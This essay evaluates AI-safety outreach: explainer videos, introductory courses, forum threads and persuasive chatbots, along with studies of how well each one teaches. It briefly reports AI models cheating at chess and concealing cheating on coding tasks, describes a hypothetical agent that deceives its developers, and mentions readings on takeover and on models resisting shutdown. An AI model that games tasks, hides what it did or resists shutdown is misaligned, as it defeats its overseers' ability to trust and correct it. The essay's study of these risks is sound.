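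Floyd then explains how training can produce unintended goals, comparing it to the training of an animal. Good behavior can also be a pretense, like that of a job applicant who professes to love the company but only wants the salary. He distinguishes three cases:

- Agent 2 genuinely tries to do what people ask, but sometimes flatters them.
- Agent 3 has acquired the wrong goals, but doesn't regard people as enemies.
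- Agent 4 understands that its goals conflict with people's and deceives them.

This is good teaching, because someone who remembers Agent 3 is unlikely to think that misalignment means hatred.

The video deals with objections in brief asides. For example, Floyd says that a reasonable person might find it far-fetched that an AI would deceive its makers, and replies that current systems have already hacked a chess game to win and learned to hide their cheating on coding tasks. These examples show that models can cheat and conceal it, but they don't show that a future model would conspire to escape human control. One critic complained that the video omits important caveats, including how heavily the scenario depends on its authors' judgment. Another, Matt Reardon, objected mainly that it doesn't make an argument. A story can show how one step might lead to the next without giving a reason to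 think it would.

The channels also ask viewers to do different things. Partway through, Floyd tells viewers to pause and decide whether they would stop using Agent 4 if they sat on the committee in charge. This makes them think, but more about strategy than about how misalignment arises. According to Michaël Trazzi's *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025), the video ends with a section on what to do and links to career advice, courses and the campaign group ControlAI. Miles has made a career advice video that links to 80,000 Hours. Rational Animations made a video with ControlAI, which offers a tool for emailing elected representatives.

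### Clear videos that taught very little

Derek Muller studied how to teach physics by video before he started the YouTube channel Veritasium. *Saying the wrong thing* (Muller, Bewes and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment in which first-year students at the University of Sydney answered 26 multiple-choice questions about Newton's first two laws, watched one of four videos, assigned at random, and answered the same questions again.

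The exposition was a short, lecture-style explanation. The extended exposition added interesting material that wasn't on the test, which made it as long as the dialogue. The refutation, like a refutation text, added common misconceptions and explained why they were wrong. In the dialogue, a student voiced the same misconceptions and worked through them with a tutor.

| Video | Length (min:sec) | Students | Average gain out of 26 |
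| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dialogue | 11:22 | 92 | 4.77 |
| Refutation | 9:33 | 86 | 4.41 |
| Extended exposition | 11:22 | 95 | 2.41 |
| Exposition | 7:02 | 91 | 1.77 |

One misconception was that a ball thrown into the air carries an upward force from the hand, which gradually fades. The exposition simply said that gravity is the only force acting on the ball. In the dialogue, the student described the fading force, and the tutor asked how a hand could push a ball it was no longer touching.

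The dialogue beat the short exposition by 0.83 standard deviations and the refutation beat it by 0.79, about twice the average advantage of refutation texts. Some of that may be due to the extra time, since the dialogue's advantage over the extended exposition, which was just as long, was about 0.56. Students with little physics background benefited most, and the misconceptions did not harm the advanced students.

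Students took part wherever they liked, and Muller and colleagues excluded 314 of the original 678, for reasons such as watching more than one video or not finishing the test. Excluding people after assigning them at random can make the groups less comparable. Students took the second test straight after the video, so it didn't measure how much they remembered later.

Students found the less effective video clearer. In a talk transcribed in Hubstaff Talent's *English Transcription Sample*, Muller recalls that students he interviewed called the exposition clear, concise and easy to understand, while most of those who saw the dialogue called it confusing. The exposition raised the average score from 6 to 6.3, while the dialogue raised it to 11. One student who had just watched the exposition remembered it as stating the misconception, that the ball was "slowly decreasing in force". Others,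 according to THE Journal's *Helll-ooo! Watching Videos Does Not Necessarily Lead to Learning* (2015), said they hadn't needed to pay much attention because they already knew how such things worked.

Students' confidence was also a poor guide to how much they had learned. Muller and Sharma (2007) report in *Tackling misconceptions in introductory physics using multimedia presentations* that confidence rose by 0.6 to 0.7 points on a seven-point scale in every group, regardless of how much the students had learned.

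The experiment doesn't show that a clear explanation is "worse than no instruction at all", as Muller concludes in the talk, where he argues that it makes students more confident in their old ideas. No group went without a video, and in the published results even the short exposition produced a small gain. The smaller gain reported in the talk may come from students with the least physics background, whose median score on the second test was about 6.

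An alignment video could use the same method. One character might say that when a chatbot misbehaves, its programmers should find the faulty line of code and correct it. The other could ask who wrote that line, and together they would work out that the behavior came from training. The first character should voice only misunderstandings, not forecasts that informed people share.

About 25 people per group would usually be enough to detect an effect as large as Muller's from such a video, and about 100 per group would be enough to detect an effect half that size. The study would need to compare the video with an exposition of equal length and test participants on what the arguments claim.

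It may be harder to persuade a channel to publish the more confusing version. Muller's students received course credit for taking part, but YouTube viewers can leave at any time. Anyone who judges a video by watch time therefore has a reason to keep it easy.

### Counting minutes

In 2025, Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen tried to work out which AI safety channels give donors the most for their money. Their *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (2025) takes its name from a charity evaluator known for publishing its calculations. It proposes this measure:

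**Quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × video length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity × alignment of message**

The first three terms give the minutes people watched. Audience quality is 1 for a person chosen at random from the world's population and higher for people with more influence or more relevant skills. Fidelity covers how important the message is and how well the video conveys it, with Miles's average video set at 1. Alignment of message refers to the evaluator's values, not to AI alignment, and runs from 1 for exactly the message the evaluator wants to -1 for its opposite. The channel's score is the total divided by the cost.

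For Miles's own channel, multiplying views by video length gives about 96 million minutes. Abramovitch and Chen assumed that people watched 33% of each video, which reduces the total to 31.6 million. They then multiplied this by 12 for audience quality and by 1 for each of the other two factors, giving an adjusted total of about 379 million minutes. At an estimated cost of $1 million, that is 379 adjusted minutes per dollar.

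Miles then corrected the figures in the comments. YouTube had recorded 46.4 million minutes on his channel, and he estimated another 97.3 million for his Computerphile videos about AI. He also thought that he had received only about $300,000. Chen replied that the $1 million was meant to include the value of unpaid work. The score depends heavily on these choices:

| Version | Viewer minutes | Cost | Adjusted minutes per dollar |
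| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original estimate | 31.6 million | $1 million | 379 |
| Original, with audience quality of 4 | 31.6 million | $1 million | 126 |
| Miles's recorded minutes | 46.4 million | $1 million | 557 |
| Computerphile included | 143.7 million | $1 million | 1,724 |
| Computerphile included, grants only | 143.7 million | $300,000 | 5,747 |

Abramovitch and Chen gave Rational Animations the audience quality of 4 shown in the second row. They gave Miles a 12, partly because Abramovitch had asked about 50 people, mostly at social events in San Francisco, to name AI safety YouTubers, and everyone mentioned Miles first. Three said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. These answers are a reason to value his audience if the goal is to recruit researchers. They are less relevant to teaching the general public, where a newcomer with no technical background counts as much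 as a computer science student.

Fidelity comes closest to measuring understanding, but Abramovitch set it by watching the videos and discussing them with others. He gave Trazzi's TikTok interview clips 0.1, and Trazzi argued for 0.9. Trazzi settled on 0.45 after another commenter objected and he compared the clips with other channels, but nobody in the exchange had asked viewers what they had learned from the clips.

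A commenter who makes interactive training videos objected that YouTube measures exposure but not whether viewers understood anything or changed their beliefs, so the study really measured cost per view. Another commenter, Michael Dickens, doubted that the hundredth minute of viewing matters as much as the first. When the channels are ranked by views per dollar instead, Trazzi's TikTok clips come out well ahead, with 217 against 7 for Miles.

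Abramovitch replied to Dickens that viewer minutes are an imperfect "proxy for engagement", and that the value of additional minutes falls only slightly. He suggested that few people have ever taken action because of a video lasting a minute or less. Elsewhere in the comments, he said donors are really trying to buy thought, career changes, protests or letters to the government.

For someone learning an argument with several premises, the later minutes of a video could well be worth more than the first, which might only say that some experts are worried. But an hour of repetition would add little. The value of the extra minutes depends on what they contain, which total viewing time doesn't measure.

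Trazzi's own objection was that if the goal is action, the measure should count actions. His best example is a video by the channel Siliconversations that urged people to spend 17 seconds emailing their representatives. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email per 40 views. The Rational Animations video with ControlAI had 1.4 million views, but Trazzi believes it led to far fewer emails. He proposed multiplying views by the share of viewers who do what the video asks. This would be a better measure for a campaigner, but like watch time, it doesn't tell a teacher whether viewers understood the argument. A person can send an email in 17 seconds without being able to explain why a capable system might resist being turned off.

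### What AI in Context learned from two videos

In December 2025, the AI in Context team reviewed its first two long videos. The second was about Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI that had called itself "MechaHitler".

| | *AI 2027* video | "MechaHitler" video |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share watched | 29% | 35% |
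| Estimated cost, with staff time | $160,000 | $174,000 |
| Reported cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |

The team had expected the first video to get 15,000 to 50,000 views. It credited the success to the story format, the cinematic look, Floyd's charm and knowledge, a strong opening, and repeated testing of titles and thumbnails. These are sensible guesses about why people clicked and kept watching, but two videos are too few to tell which of them mattered.

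On average, people watched about 10 of the first video's roughly 35 minutes. Floyd's explanation of how misalignment arises comes well into the story, after OpenBrain has built Agent 4. Many viewers therefore probably heard about extinction near the start but left before the explanation. Putting a short explanation earlier might teach more people, even if it weakened the suspense.

Reactions were mostly favorable, and 97.3% of the people who rated the first video liked it. Some commenters called it alarmist or too speculative, and others said that language models only predict text and could never become superintelligent. A like doesn't show whether someone understood the video, as Muller's students showed. The comments could be more informative if two people read a random sample and counted how many describe the AI's goals correctly, though commenters may differ from other viewers.

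The team said it lacked good data on who was watching or whether the videos changed anyone's behavior. It valued an hour of viewing at between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour reading the 80,000 Hours website. For the first video, the equivalent of one reading hour therefore cost between about 33 cents and $33. The team considered even $33 reasonable compared with its other programs, but the hundredfold range makes viewing figures a poor guide to the videos' value.

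80,000 Hours' *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means* (2025) gives another reason for making the video: the broader public should join the conversation about fast AI progress. Viewers could do that whether or not the video persuaded them, as long as they understood the disagreement.

### News items and clips about extinction

The Existential Risk Observatory tries to inform the public about threats to humanity's survival. For its study *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public* (2023), Alexia Georgiadis ran ten online surveys with 50 people each. Participants answered questions before and after seeing one news article or video. The material included a 500-word Vox article, a CNN clip about Stephen Hawking's warning and a video of Elon Musk.

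Before and after watching a video, participants listed the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction within a century. Georgiadis counted a person as more aware if AI moved up the list or appeared on it for the first time. The share of participants who became more aware ranged from 26% to 64% across the surveys, with an average of 40%. Participants' average estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

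The list is a weak measure of belief. More than 90% of people don't mention AI or robots when first asked, according to a comment by someone involved in the research. After watching a clip about AI and extinction, they could add AI to the list simply because they remember what the clip was about. The rise in the estimated probability is harder to explain that way, but the study had no control group, and participants could easily guess what the researchers hoped to find.

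Videos raised awareness more than articles did, and the difference was statistically significant. But the videos featured celebrities such as Musk and Hawking, so the speakers may have mattered more than the format. Each survey had only 50 people, so chance alone could move a result of 40% by about 14 percentage points in either direction. The participants came from Prolific, a paid survey platform, and a commenter on the study warned that its American users are unusually liberal and well educated.

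The Observatory's founder later used this kind of survey to estimate the effect of its media work. In a comment on Abramovitch and Chen's study, he reported that an average of 22% of people had lastingly changed their minds, and he estimated the total at around 1.8 million, based mostly on newspapers' circulation. This probably overstates the effect, because survey participants are paid to read an article, while many people who buy a newspaper never open the page it is on.

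A reader of Georgiadis's results who was planning a similar project asked how to measure outreach without treating fear as a good result. The reader didn't want success to mean that "X% more people now have a new nightmare". Someone involved in the research replied that this was unavoidable and that people have a right to know about the danger. People may well have that right, but outreach can be measured without counting fear as success. Georgiadis could have measured understanding by asking the same 500 people why an AI might cause extinction without hating anyone.

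No published study appears to have put such a question to viewers of Miles, Rational Animations or AI in Context.

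## Introductory courses

Course organizers meet the same participants every week, so they can find out what those participants understand far more easily than video producers can with their viewers. But the published evaluations of these courses mostly cover attendance, satisfaction and careers.

The best-known courses come from BlueDot Impact, a London nonprofit, and began with an AI safety reading group in Cambridge. In *How educational courses help build fields*, co-founder Jamie Bernardi recalls that newcomers couldn't follow the discussions of papers and didn't return, while experienced members kept explaining the same basic ideas. Dewi Erwan, who later co-founded BlueDot with Bernardi, and Richard Ngo, then a PhD student at Cambridge, wrote an introductory curriculum for the group. The curriculum became AGI Safety Fundamentals. Erwan opened it to online applicants during the pandemic,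 and 230 people applied.

### One week as a participant

Most people now start with BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*, a free course that takes 25 hours over five days or five weeks. In the five-week version, participants read and write for about three hours each week, then join about eight others for a two-hour video call led by an AI safety expert.

The third week is on "pathways to harm". The March 2026 version, BlueDot Impact's *Unit 3*, began with 55 minutes of reading on catastrophic scenarios, threat models, bioterrorism, coups and how AI systems could defeat humanity. According to the outline in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 5*, participants then had 35 minutes to rank the threats before choosing one of four topics: the concentration of power, gradual disempowerment, pandemics or the collapse of critical infrastructure. Those who chose the concentration of power spent another 50 minutes on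 Floyd's *AI 2027* video and an article about coups.

*AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) describes the discussions in an earlier BlueDot course. In one activity, people think about a question alone, discuss it with a partner, then share their answers with the group. In another, partners teach each other part of the material. This works like a longer version of Ranney and Clark's 40-second exercise, because people soon notice when they don't understand a step they are trying to teach. Participants said the discussions helped them understand the readings, meet people and keep up with the work.

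The March readings included *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, which is about whether AI systems could overpower humanity if they tried. A companion piece, *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, explains why they might try, but BlueDot offered it only as optional reading in a different course. A participant could therefore have finished the week able to describe a takeover but not explain why a system would attempt one.

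### The order of the arguments

BlueDot Impact has since revised the course. In the September 2026 outline of *AGI Strategy*, participants start with what is at stake and the competition between developers, then study what drives AI progress. The third unit covers loss of control, authoritarianism and biological misuse. The fourth covers strategies, including the technical challenge, and ends with a section on objections and the participant's own assessment. In the fifth, participants plan how to contribute.

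Loss of control now has its own section, which may close the gap in the March version. But participants reach it before the technical challenge, while in Carlsmith's argument the difficulty of building safe systems comes before loss of control. A skeptic who wonders in the third week why developers can't simply build a safe system may have to wait a week for a full answer.

The change also reflects a broader aim. The original curriculum spent about half its time on the arguments for worrying about AGI and half on technical solutions. The new course is more about what governments, companies and individuals should do. In *Completing the BlueDot AGI Strategy course*, a participant who works on science and innovation in Nigeria liked this emphasis most because it drew attention to incentives and coordination failures.

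People who want more detail on alignment can take BlueDot Impact's separate technical course for researchers and engineers. *Unit 1* covers badly specified goals, models that cheat to get a reward, and Cotra's essay *Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*. The essay ranked seventh of eight in Gates and Burns's pilot with machine-learning researchers, so it may be a poor choice for skeptics in that field.

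University groups offer similar courses, and some go straight to alignment. *Week 3*, from the student group MIT AI Alignment, covers systems that learn an unintended goal even when developers chose the right objective. By the end of the week, students should be able to describe the main ways this can happen, which a teacher could use directly as a test question.

### Do the courses assign skeptics?

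The section on objections is new since the outline from earlier in 2026. One participant in the original course had wanted more counterarguments to the classic case for AI risk.

Putting objections near the end makes some sense, because people can judge an objection better once they know the argument. But participants who found the argument weak may have left by then, and those who remain have spent several weeks discussing it with a facilitator who works in AI safety.

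Some readings elsewhere in the courses are critical. In the technical course, BlueDot Impact's *Unit 3* lists a paper on whether models that resist shutdown are protecting themselves or just following ambiguous instructions. In the governance course, BlueDot Impact's *Grappling with the Intelligence Explosion* introduces an essay by the scientist Michael Nielsen, who questions whether control is the right way to think about the problem. Both are good choices, but the first challenges a piece of evidence and the second a framing. A participant could read both without learning of Thorstad's objection that few agents would pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity.

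### What the evaluations measured

All the BlueDot figures below come from the organizers. The Harvard figures come from the university's evaluation of a for-credit course on alignment taught by the computer scientist Boaz Barak.

| Course | Outcome | Result | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BlueDot alignment, 2022 | Working on AI safety | 18 of 342 people at the start, 123 about two years later | None |
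| BlueDot alignment, June 2024 | Attended session 8 | 67% | 71% in the March 2024 course |
| BlueDot alignment, June 2024 | Submitted a project | 50% | 36% in the March 2024 course |
| BlueDot alignment, June 2024 | Understanding | Most people interviewed recalled the gist of the main techniques | None |
| Harvard alignment, fall 2025 | Overall rating out of 5 | 4.43 | 3.99 for the department |

None of these comparisons includes similar people who didn't take a course. No published evaluation appears to report a change in participants' views of AI risk or their scores on an independently marked test.

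BlueDot Impact's *Blog* reports that the share of people working on AI safety rose from 5% to 37%, though its count of 123 out of 342 is closer to 36%. The organizers searched online profiles and surveyed former participants to find out who was working on AI safety in 2024. They counted everyone they had offered a place, which is better than counting only those who finished.

But of the 105 additional people working on AI safety, 85 had already said in their applications that they wanted to do so. BlueDot believes that the course helped them start this work sooner, and that most of the other 20 would not have entered the field without it. If all 85 would have found such work anyway, the course raised the share by at most 6 percentage points, not 31. Jobs in the field also became more common during those two years. BlueDot could have checked how many of the 108 applicants without an offer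 entered the field, although they were probably weaker candidates.

Completion figures are also uncertain. Bernardi contrasts a completion rate of 75% to 80% with about 20% for large open online courses. When a reader asked what he meant by completion, he said he was thinking of attendance at all eight discussions and had given the 75% to 80% figure from memory. In June 2024, only 67% attended the eighth session, so no more than 67% can have attended all eight.

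Jones gives the best available account of what participants learned. The course included comprehension questions, but participants marked their own answers. Jones also drew on interviews, projects and facilitators' impressions, and concluded that participants picked up knowledge "very well". This was mainly knowledge of safety techniques. The session "What is AI alignment?" was the only one whose readings had an average rating of 4 or less. Jones thought it met its learning objectives, which were unclear, less well than the other sessions did.

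Jones lists "failing to grasp the impact of catastrophic risks" as a common problem with participants' motivation. Some participants described this way may have misunderstood the arguments, and others may have understood them but disagreed. Organizers who want a course to motivate people have little reason to distinguish the two groups.

### Learning and the feeling of learning

Research on teaching gives some reason to expect the discussion format to work. In *Active learning increases student performance in science, engineering, and mathematics*, Freeman, Eddy and colleagues combined 225 studies that compared traditional lectures with active learning, such as solving problems or discussing questions in class. Active learning raised scores on exams and tests of concepts by 0.47 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student in an active class outscored about 68%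 of those in a lecture.

This result doesn't transfer directly to BlueDot. Freeman and colleagues compared active classes with lectures, but most BlueDot applicants would otherwise read the free curriculum alone or do nothing. University science courses also have answers that an instructor can check. In a discussion of whether AI systems would seek power, a group of eight could leave with the same misreading unless the facilitator catches it.

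Participants may not notice the problem themselves. In 2019, Louis Deslauriers and colleagues taught Harvard physics students through both active classes and polished lectures. The students felt they had learned more from the lectures but scored higher after the active classes. Muller's students had also preferred the clear video that taught them less. Students can mistake the effort of working something out for confusion, and a fluent explanation can make a subject seem easier than it is.

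*Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports a similar pattern in students' impressions. In classes with a lot of group activity, 67.5% of students felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in lecture-based classes. But in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomized trial, medical students felt they learned more from active sessions. The researchers suggest these more advanced students may have been better at judging their own learning.

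Harvard (2025) reports a rating of 4.43 from 35 of the 65 students. Students could have given this rating whether they learned well or poorly.

Some newer courses ask participants to recall what they have read, which is closer to a test. *Reflections on Lens Academy AI Risk Fundamentals* describes a program that combines recall exercises with discussion and feedback. Its readings center on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Using one main book probably makes the argument easier to follow, but participants practice recalling only one side's case unless the exercises include objections from outside the book.

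### Teaching or recruitment?

One criticism of these courses is that they select people who already agree and then recruit them into the field. BlueDot's descriptions support much of this criticism. The *AGI Strategy* page is written for readers who have watched the talks and "don't think the people building AGI have a serious plan". According to Bernardi, most participants in the original course had already read a book or a few blog posts about AI safety.

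The application process narrows the group further. In April 2026, Li-Lian Ang of BlueDot Impact wrote that the organization rejected more than half of applicants to *AGI Strategy* and looked for people "already taking action", for example by applying for jobs or writing about AI. It rejected about 75% of applicants to the governance course. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* describes the organization as running "a talent pipeline, not just a course", with staff who look for promising participants and introduce them to employers.

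Bernardi argues that education and advocacy are different tasks. People put time into a course only if they are already motivated, so if few people care about a subject, he recommends starting with talks or blog posts. He also thinks a group open to everyone serves nobody well, as the Cambridge reading group had shown. Because BlueDot publishes its curriculum, outsiders can study and criticize it without taking part.

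This is a reasonable defense of a professional training program, but it also means that BlueDot's results provide little evidence about naive or skeptical newcomers. BlueDot directs people who haven't thought seriously about the risks to a self-paced course that takes 90 minutes, according to BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1*. The outline of BlueDot Impact's *Future of AI* places loss of control in the third of four units, after terrorism and authoritarianism. The people who know least therefore get the least time on the alignment arguments, and they have no group in which to raise doubts.

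The original course also faced the opposite criticism, that it would draw attention to AGI and inspire people to build it. Bernardi took this seriously but replied that most applicants wanted to work on safety, and that after ChatGPT's release the course could add little to public interest. Someone can understand the arguments well and still act on them in a way the teacher dislikes.

Bernardi concedes that because participants are already interested, "you'll never know" what they would have done without the course. But BlueDot could find out by randomly choosing who starts first.

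### A trial with a waiting list

*AGI Strategy* runs every month and has more applicants than places, so it is well suited to a randomized trial. BlueDot would select applicants as usual, test them all, and randomly assign half to start immediately and half to start ten weeks later. Both groups would take the test again when the first group finished its five-week course, and once more four weeks later. The second group would then start the course, so nobody would lose a place by taking part.

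The test could be worth 20 points. Half would come from true-or-false questions about the content of the arguments. For the other half, participants would explain in their own words why a system might resist being shut down, then name a serious objection and the premise it is directed against. Two people would mark these answers without knowing who had taken the course, and an informed skeptic would help write the marking guide. The researchers would record participants' p(doom) and career plans separately.

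Suppose the course group gains 4 points over five weeks and the waiting group gains 1. The course then accounts for the 3-point difference. If scores have a standard deviation of 4 points, that is an effect of 0.75 standard deviations.

To be useful, the trial should also be able to detect a smaller effect, such as 0.3 standard deviations, or 1.2 points on this test. A common standard is to accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. These choices correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 on a bell curve, and the number of people needed in each group is:

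2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.3² = 15.68 ÷ 0.09 ≈ 174.2

Rounding up gives 175 people per group, or 350 in total. The 2 is there because chance affects both groups' averages. Detecting an effect of 0.47, the average in Freeman and colleagues' analysis, would take only 71 people per group.

In practice the trial would have to be larger. People in the same discussion group influence one another, so their scores are not fully independent. If differences between groups of eight account for 5% of the variation in the course participants' scores, the trial would need about 205 people in each half. If a quarter of them skip the final test, BlueDot would have to enroll about 274 in each half, or 548 altogether. That should be feasible for an organization that reports having trained more than 10,000 people since 2022.

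The researchers should pay everyone to take the final test, including people who stopped attending, and compare the groups as originally assigned, because enrolling more people wouldn't remove the bias from dropouts.

The waiting group might also study in the meantime. In *Reading group for BlueDot AGI Strategy curriculum*, an applicant who didn't get a place describes plans to study the same material with others. If many people on the waiting list did this, the course would look less effective than it is. One solution is to add a third group that gets the reading list but no discussions. Comparing it with the course group would show how much the discussions and the facilitator add to the readings.

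All of these participants would still be BlueDot applicants. To learn whether the course works for skeptics, the researchers could pay people who reject the arguments to join the trial, place one or two in each discussion group, and ask them afterward whether the course stated their objections fairly.

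## Answering individual objections on forums and through chatbots

Course organizers have to choose the readings before they know what each participant doubts. On a forum or with a chatbot, newcomers state their own objections and get replies to them. Someone who accepts that AI could become very capable but expects people to keep control of it can skip the material on capability and ask about control.

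### Asking other people

LessWrong, a forum known for its discussions of AI risk, has hosted a series of threads for beginners. *All AGI Safety questions welcome (especially basic ones)* invites people to ask even questions they worry "seem dumb", and tells them they needn't search for an answer first. The series also ran on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, where leillustrations and Stampy (2023) posted the July 2023 thread.

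In one EA Forum thread, also called *All AGI Safety questions welcome (especially basic ones)*, someone asked whether any researchers were trying to align AI with the interests of even a few species of pets and livestock, and pointed out that there are thousands of other species to consider. Another user replied that most of the technical difficulty lies in getting a system to hold any particular values reliably, which is about equally hard for one person's values, humanity's values or those of all sentient life. They added that people mostly talk about "human values" because they are talking to other humans.

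This reply corrects a likely misreading, that alignment is hard mainly because people can't agree on whose values to use. But the person asking may not have made that mistake and may have been raising a moral question, which the reply doesn't settle. Even if researchers learn to align a system with any values they like, someone still has to decide whether those values should include concern for cows.

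We don't know whether the person who asked could explain the difference afterward, because nobody tests people who post in these threads.

Replies also go out of date. In a LessWrong thread from the series *All AGI Safety questions welcome*, someone explained why AI systems probably weren't already hiding dangerous abilities. The writer said nobody could rule it out, but knew of no system that could plan over days or weeks in the real world, and suggested starting to worry when one could. This was a good answer because it gave newcomers something to watch for. However, the reassurance no longer holds, and people can still find it in the old thread.

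There seem to be no data on who asks questions, who answers them or who leaves without posting. People who find a beginners' thread on LessWrong have probably seen the arguments already, and skeptics who expect an unfriendly reception may never post.

AISafety.info, which Robert Miles started under the name Stampy, is more organized, with answers written by volunteers and paid editors. *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch* reported that 280 answers were online, including replies to common objections. The site's *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI* describes a chatbot that answers less common questions by searching a database of alignment literature and summarizing what it finds, with citations. Unlike someone who wrote an old forum post, the editors can correct an answer that everyone will see.

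AISafety.info aims to inform people about the risk of extinction without advocating any policy, according to a draft statement. It tries to present all the major positions where AI safety researchers disagree with each other. But newcomers also need to know where critics such as Thorstad disagree with these researchers, and people on one side of that disagreement write the site's replies.

The team worries, among other things, that the site could do harm by convincing readers that AI will be very powerful without convincing them that alignment is hard. Those readers might want to build such AI sooner. If a survey measured only how important readers think AI will be, this result would look like a success.

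In 2023, Steven Kaas, who led the writers, reported that the site had 15,000 visitors in 30 days, but he thought this was weak evidence about the longer term. In March 2026, the team was asking visitors to take a three-minute survey to help set the site's priorities, according to a copy of the front page kept by Longterm Wiki. Adding two or three questions about the content of the arguments would give the team its first measure of whether readers understand them.

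### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The best evidence for tailored replies comes from people who believe conspiracy theories. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, tested the idea that each believer has their own reasons, so a standard rebuttal may address the wrong ones. Psychologists had often explained such beliefs instead by the needs they satisfy, such as a need for certainty, which would make facts nearly useless against them.

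The researchers recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each person described the theory and the evidence for it in their own words. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, condensed the description into a short statement, and the person rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned people to discuss either the theory or an unrelated topic with the model. In conversations about the theory, the model received the person's reasons and rating, along with instructions to change their mind. Each conversation had three rounds and lasted about eight minutes. Afterward, people rated their belief again.

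In the first experiment, belief fell by about 21% among people who discussed their theory and by 1% in the control group. More than a quarter of the first group ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. In a second experiment, the declines were 19% and 3%. When the researchers followed up after ten days and two months, belief had not changed significantly since the end of the conversation. The effect was smaller among people who considered the theory extremely important to their view of the world, but their belief still fell by about 6 points more than in the control group.

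The control group in these experiments read nothing about its theories, so the results don't show whether a conversation works better than a good text. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison in the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Some people discussed their theory about the attack with a language model, while others read a list of the known facts. Belief fell by 5.6 points more after the conversation than after the list in the Trump experiment (472 participants), and by 6.5 points more in the Kirk experiment (1,042 participants). A conversation also demands more attention than a list, so tailoring may not explain the whole difference.

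The Trump experiment is the closer parallel to AI risk because almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives. The model relied less on evidence than it had with older conspiracy theories, and more often emphasized what was still unknown or asked what evidence would support the person's suspicions. This still reduced belief in the conspiracy theory, but it didn't significantly increase trust in the official explanation. A newcomer to alignment could likewise drop the idea of hateful machines and still find the arguments weak.

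It is less clear whether people apply what they learned to new events. A second attempt on Trump's life came two months after the first. People who had discussed the first with the model had about half the odds of believing that the truth about the second would stay hidden from most people. But the conversations in the Kirk experiment made no significant difference to conspiracy beliefs about a later shooting at a Michigan church.

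Like the research on refutation texts, these studies are better evidence about correcting factual mistakes than about discussing premises that informed people dispute.

### Facts, speakers and suspicion

*Just the facts* describes an experiment in which 1,297 people had one of several versions of the debunking conversation. The model still reduced belief when the researchers told people it would try to change their minds, when they asked people to debate it, when it kept its explanations short, and when it offered information without otherwise trying to persuade. The effect disappeared only when the researchers told the model to persuade people without presenting counterevidence.

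For anyone building a chatbot about AI risk, being open about its purpose may have little downside, and a friendly tone is unlikely to make up for a lack of substance.

Whether people thought they were talking to an AI also made no significant difference. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, the researchers introduced the same model to some as an AI tool and to others as a human expert. A well-informed volunteer on a forum could presumably be just as convincing, but would need the relevant facts at hand and the patience to type them out for each person.

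People do care whose side the speaker is on. For *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which argued for the economists' view. Among participants who saw no warning about bias, agreement with the misconception fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Others first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favored sources aligned with the opposing party, and saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with one of that party's politicians. Their agreement fell by 0.86 points, 28% less.

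The warning therefore weakened the effect but left most of it intact. People who saw it also wrote more and argued back more, which DiGiuseppe and Robison interpret as people defending their party's side. This is a drawback if the aim is to change beliefs, but in a lesson, someone who argues back may learn more than someone who agrees.

A chatbot about AI risk would attract similar suspicions. A skeptic could reasonably wonder whether a campaign group built it to alarm people, or an AI company trained the underlying model to make its products seem safe or powerful.

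### Samin's chatbot

In October 2025, Mikhail Samin (2025) announced a chatbot designed to convince people that AI could kill everyone. The post was titled *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*, where "x-risk-pilling" is internet slang for converting someone to a belief in existential risk.

The method came from Samin's conversations with people ranging from Uber drivers to the staff of members of parliament. Samin listens for what a person still needs to know to see the danger, which their questions usually reveal, and then explains it in a way they will find intuitive. The chatbot is supposed to do the same. It asks people for their age and profession so it can adapt its explanations, and invites them to say why they doubt that AI will kill everyone.

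This is a sensible way to find a misreading, but it applies the deficit model to individuals by assuming that anyone who disagrees is missing something.

In the LessWrong discussion of *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*, one commenter told the chatbot that building advanced AI was like playing Russian roulette with five of the six chambers loaded, and that people should therefore stop. The chatbot kept trying to convince the commenter that all six were loaded, whereas a tutor would have asked why they thought one was empty. The commenter already put the danger at about 83% and wanted development to stop, so raising the number would have achieved little.

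A developer of AISafety.info's chatbot found that Samin's chatbot explained well but wasn't curious about what the user thought. The developer's own team had struggled with the same problem. A language model pushed to take more interest in the user tends to start agreeing with everything, and correcting for that makes it stick to its original position.

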